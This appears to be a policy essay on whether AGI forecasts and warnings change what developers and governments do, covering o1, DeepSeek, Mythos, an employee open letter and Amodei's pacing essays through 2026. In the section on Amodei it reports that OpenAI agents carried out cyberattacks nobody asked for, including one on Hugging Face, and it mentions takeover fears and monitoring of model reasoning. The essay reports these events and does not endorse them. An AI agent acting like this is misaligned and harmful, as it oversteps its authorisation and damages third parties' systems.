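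Breit's secrecy effort began without a government order, but it lasted because the state took it over. A government could also take over secrecy about AI methods. It could then threaten employees who want to tell the public that the danger has changed, as American officials threatened Rotblat. Any arrangement to keep AI methods secret therefore needs a protected way for employees to report that a rival has stopped or that a safety test has failed.

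War made it much easier for physicists to agree. By June 1940 almost everyone in Breit's circle wanted to keep discoveries from the same enemy. AI researchers don't agree on who the dangerous developer is, and many would name one another's employers. Their situation is closer to that of the physicists at Columbia and in Paris in spring 1939, when each side had its own reasons and neither fully trusted the other.

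Joliot's hopes for industrial funding helped end the 1939 agreement, although nobody had yet built a reactor. AI companies have far more money at stake. That gives them a reason to hide their methods but also tempts them to announce results early, as Tonix did when it issued a press release ten months before the paper appeared.

The physicists' secrets were mostly facts that any competent laboratory could measure, so silence kept them secret only until somebody else did the experiment. A claim that a certain method will lead to AGI is like the graphite measurement in that a rival can test it, but only with the right resources. The Germans' trouble with graphite suggests that a developer without enough computing power would gain little from the claim.

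A forecast is different because nobody can confirm it by experiment. The nearest thing to a timing claim in this history is Szilard's warning in the mid-1930s that a chain reaction might be possible. It didn't prepare the British government, and there is no sign that it sped up anyone's research. But Szilard was an obscure refugee with no experimental evidence, so the response to his warning is a poor guide to how people would react to a forecast from the head of a large AI laboratory.

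## Do claims about AGI change what developers and governments do?

Unlike Szilard in the 1930s, the leaders of today's large AI laboratories have experimental results, and governments and investors listen to them. Since 2023, they and a few outsiders have publicly made timing and direction claims. Their audiences often acted soon afterwards, but it is hard to know whether they did so because of the claims.

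The main difficulty in judging whether claims about AGI influence policy is that AI was visibly improving the whole time. A legislator who hears that AGI is near has probably also noticed that chatbots have improved a lot in the past year, and either could have changed her mind. Suppose visible progress alone gives a government a 60% chance of acting within six months, and a warning raises this to 75% if warnings work. Someone who is 50% confident that warnings work, and then sees the government act within six months of one, should raise her confidence to only about 56%.

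The best evidence that a claim about AGI changed a decision is the decision-maker's own account of what changed their mind, although people misremember and have reasons to flatter themselves. A reaction within weeks of the claim is weaker evidence, and a reaction in the same year is very weak evidence.

### What OpenAI's rivals learned from o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. It also rose when o1 reasoned for longer about each problem.

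This was a direction claim backed by a working product. Rivals learned that they could turn computing power into ability in a way they had mostly neglected. But OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says that the main purpose was to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring the model. Preventing distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs, was secondary. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

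Outsiders could work out only part of the method behind OpenAI's o1. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, inferred that OpenAI was generating many reasoning chains and training on them, but could not tell how OpenAI selected the chains. Other analysts considered several explanations of how o1 worked.

The general idea behind o1 was already public. The technique of having models write out their reasoning dated from 2020, and the reference page *o1* (2024) notes that Google DeepMind and Berkeley researchers had released a related paper in August 2024. Pachocki recalls that OpenAI got its first convincing results in mid-2023, and that he and a colleague spent the night at the office wondering how to alert people. OpenAI announced o1 more than a year later. In the meantime, rivals could read the public papers, but none of them released a comparable general-purpose model. This is what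 we'd expect if they knew the idea but were giving it too little attention.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's o1. The full model, R1, followed on 20 January 2025, along with a paper explaining how DeepSeek had trained it. The paper credits OpenAI as the first to improve results by lengthening a model's reasoning, but it doesn't say that o1 changed DeepSeek's plans. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1.

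DeepSeek also had to work out its own training method. It tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and tried searching through possible continuations, but gave up on both. Rewarding correct final answers worked much better, and raised one version's accuracy on the same mathematics exam from 16% to 71%.

If o1 had no influence and DeepSeek was equally likely to finish its preview at any time in the next two years, it had about a 10% chance of finishing within ten weeks, so some influence is plausible. But reasoning training works best on a strong base model, and several laboratories had improved their base models by late 2024, so they might have succeeded at around the same time anyway. Ten weeks is also a short time to do this work from scratch. The most likely effect of o1 is that DeepSeek put more people and computing power into work it had already started.

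ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Following therefore saves them about seven months. That figure includes the effects of everything from distillation and stolen secrets to blog posts about promising techniques, so the effect of claims about direction alone must be smaller.

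### Warnings that may have recruited developers

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Yudkowsky is best known for arguing that AGI will probably kill everyone. Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

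Altman's message is weaker evidence than it appears, even though he helped to make that last decision. Smoking Robot presents it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had criticised Altman and other developers two months earlier, and telling a critic that he caused what he fears is an effective insult whether or not it is true. Altman was also recalling events from more than seven years before. Finally, Yudkowsky had promoted AGI before he began to warn against it, so his enthusiasm may have recruited more people than his warnings did.

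Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field in 2014 because of the progress he had seen, and was working on AI's risks by 2016. He came to believe that the size of those risks depended on who built AI and how, which led him to help found Anthropic. Concern about the danger was therefore one reason for creating another developer. This supports Leake's fear that warnings produce ambitious builders as well as cautious ones, although Amodei doesn't attribute his decision to any particular warning.

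### Forecasts and the race with China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and expected the American government to become closely involved in building it to stay ahead of China. Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme to build AGI.

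The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) first recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Leading AI and data-centre companies would get multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a high national priority rating. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are quite different goals, and the recommendation gives no date for either.

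Aschenbrenner may have influenced the Commission, but this is poorly documented. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a programme for years and that Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream. His essay came before the recommendation, which suggests influence, but the commissioners gave other reasons. Reuters quoted the commissioner Jacob Helberg as saying that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can shift the balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024).

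Critics pointed out that the Commission's report, at nearly 800 pages, gave no real evidence that China was racing. Like the Americans who feared a missile gap, the Commission may have been reacting to a race its rival had not joined. If so, the influential claim was about China's intentions, and forecasters would have done little to weaken it by keeping quiet about when AGI might arrive.

The recommendation was still a proposal when Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners the following February. Axios reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, and little interest in regulating AI. By May, DeepSeek's working model had become an argument for racing, as Sputnik had. The Washington Times (2025) reported that month that commissioner Michael Kuiken wanted Americans to learn from DeepSeek's sudden gains and to assume that China's best work was "behind the curtain".

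*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes an American company automating AI research in 2027. It has one ending in which the race continues and AI kills everyone, and another in which developers slow down. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance worried that China would not pause too.

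Vance's answer shows that a claim about when AGI will arrive can reach the top of a government, but not that reading the scenario changed anything he did. He may have held the same view of China beforehand. The co-authors clearly meant the race as a warning, but a reader who already sees China as the main danger can accept their dates and conclude that America has to hurry.

### What happens when people hear that AGI is near

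An experiment can separate the effect of a claim from the effect of visible progress, because all the participants have seen the same progress but only some read the claim. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran such an experiment in 2024 with just over 2,400 American adults (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*). They randomly assigned people to read that experts expected AI to be able to replace many kinds of worker by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a control group that read no forecast. The forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing their jobs, but hardly changed their support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income.

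This is only indirect evidence about warnings of AGI. The participants read a short text about jobs that didn't mention losing control of AI, and the researchers measured their opinions immediately afterwards. A real warning may come from a famous scientist and stay in the news for weeks. The participants were ordinary adults, and a defence minister or an investor might respond very differently to the same date.

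Many people may have reacted little to claims that AGI was near because they already expected it soon. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a representative 2023 survey that asked Americans how many years away they thought AGI was. Excluding those who said it would never happen, the median answer was two years, so a forecast that year of AGI in three years would have been later than the typical respondent's own guess.

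In a 2023 survey of the public, the median forecast for "human-level" AI was five years, which differed from the median for AGI even though most researchers use the two terms for much the same thing. Many respondents probably pictured AGI as something like a better chatbot. A warning that explained what AGI could do might therefore tell the public more than one that gave only a date. The survey also found widespread support for slowing down advanced AI, so the public was already more receptive to caution than the US government was that year.

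### Mythos and the White House

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected partners access so they could fix their software first. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Companies outside Anthropic had seen the results, so officials didn't have to rely on a forecast.

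The White House then drafted an order asking developers to share new models with the government up to 90 days before release. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, calls it modest because it was voluntary and carried no penalties. But officials cancelled the signing planned for 21 May after objections from Silicon Valley. On 2 June President Trump signed a version that was still voluntary but shortened the window to up to 30 days.

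R&D World attributes the order to the launch of more powerful models, and the order's text refers to the security problems that advanced capabilities create. This is better evidence of influence than we have for any of the forecasts. But the order secured only one month's notice from companies willing to give it, which suggests that even a convincing demonstration can achieve only limited change when the industry objects.

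### Over a thousand people speaking at once

In late July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counts 1,134 signatories, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI, but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately.

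The letter largely avoids the unilateralist's curse because so many people signed it. Its signatories also worked for competing firms, which makes it harder to dismiss as one company's marketing. Like people who use Cashman's contract, they were partly protected by their numbers. Still, the signatures represent far fewer than 1,134 independent judgements. The cautious request probably attracted people who would have refused to sign a demand for a pause.

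The letter suggested that automated AI research was both close (a timing claim) and powerful (a direction claim). Developers learned little from this, because the signatories were describing what their own employers believed. Legislators and policy researchers could learn more from it.

Two groups of policy researchers wrote proposals explicitly in response to the letter. Lifland (a co-author of *AI 2027*), Halstead and colleagues (2026) spent most of a week writing *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes domestic rules. They argued that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and less to steal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found evidence of rapid progress towards automated research but were unsure how much it would speed up AI, or whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh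 its drawbacks.

Their recommendations include giving the government more information about automated research, preparing to verify international agreements, and extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. The letter was a request for help in slowing down, but it contributed in a small way to the case for competing harder. Both groups already worked on AI policy, so the letter changed what they wrote that summer more than what they cared about.

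### Pachocki and Amodei

On 6 September Pachocki wrote that, based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expected that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He thought that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. At the same time, OpenAI published an account of using AI to speed up its own research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

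Pachocki's warning gives rival developers who believe it a reason to follow OpenAI as well as a reason to slow down. Rivals learn from it that OpenAI's chief scientist has unpublished evidence for a particular route to more powerful AI. He also says that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

Pachocki's essay is very unlikely to have caused the two investments in recursive self-improvement that were reported alongside it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, a Bloomberg report on the essay's publication, says that investors are flooding into the field. One start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, raised $650 million and another, Inherent, raised $50 million. Both deals already appear in that report, and Inherent had raised its money earlier in the year. Later investments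 might owe something to the essay, but nobody has shown that they do.

A few days later Amodei called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes his change of mind to two developments. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI agents had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

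Amodei gives the clearest explanation of cause in any of these cases, and he credits events. He cites Pachocki's essay to show that self-improvement is beginning across the industry, and he borrows the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' letter. He seems to have taken supporting evidence and a slogan from those claims. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when a well-known open letter called for one, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. For him at least, similar warnings had an effect only once models were more capable.

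According to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon endorsed Amodei's call, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted it. Their responses came so soon after the essay that it must have prompted them. However, NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that Amodei thought companies might need limited exemptions from antitrust law before they could coordinate on safety. Until they have those exemptions, an executive can endorse a joint slowdown with little risk of having to carry it out.

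### Washington and Beijing

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called it a Cold War playbook. Amodei had asked for cooperation with China, but also for tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". The Brussels Times argues that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while America was ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the warning was sincere but that accepting it would be bad for China.

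Trump refused to slow AI development and wrote that he wanted AI "exactly where it is". When he met Xi Jinping in Washington later that September, the two governments agreed to set up a line for reporting AI incidents and to meet again within two months, but they didn't agree to slow down. The White House also produced a voluntary accord with leading companies, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to his proposal that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory.

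Amodei's essay and the Hugging Face attack both came before the two agreements, so either might have influenced them. We'd expect governments to create an incident hotline after an incident, whereas a forecast of AGI alone would give them no particular reason to do so. The accord fits the essay more closely, because it includes a measure similar to one Amodei had just proposed, but the timing and the similarity are the only evidence that the essay influenced it.

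### What followed by December

In October Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anthropic had also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

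Olle Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly small in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes for the sake of argument that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models, so six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. The total delay could be shorter in practice, since researchers can use the previous model while they wait.

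Outsiders also can't easily check that Anthropic slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that only Anthropic knew when it had originally planned to train its next model. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October, and said the reason was to protect its models from theft. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new models in September and November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines.

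The delay is still better documented than any other slowdown that followed these claims, but it happened at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, where he had authority and didn't need his essay to persuade the company. If other developers had delayed training and cited his argument as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence that such claims change what developers do.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic induces other developers to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, even if it also encourages them to adopt better safety practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Rivals deciding how fast to move may pay more attention to the company's next model than to anything he writes.

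In the November essay Amodei also asked for legislation, including a limit on how soon developers can use new models to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote on 3 December that Democrats would take control of both houses of Congress in January. He also wrote that Huang, who had opposed Amodei on China all year, was appearing before a Senate committee that day. If the new Congress passes a limit, the election will be a possible cause, along with the warnings and the progress of AI.
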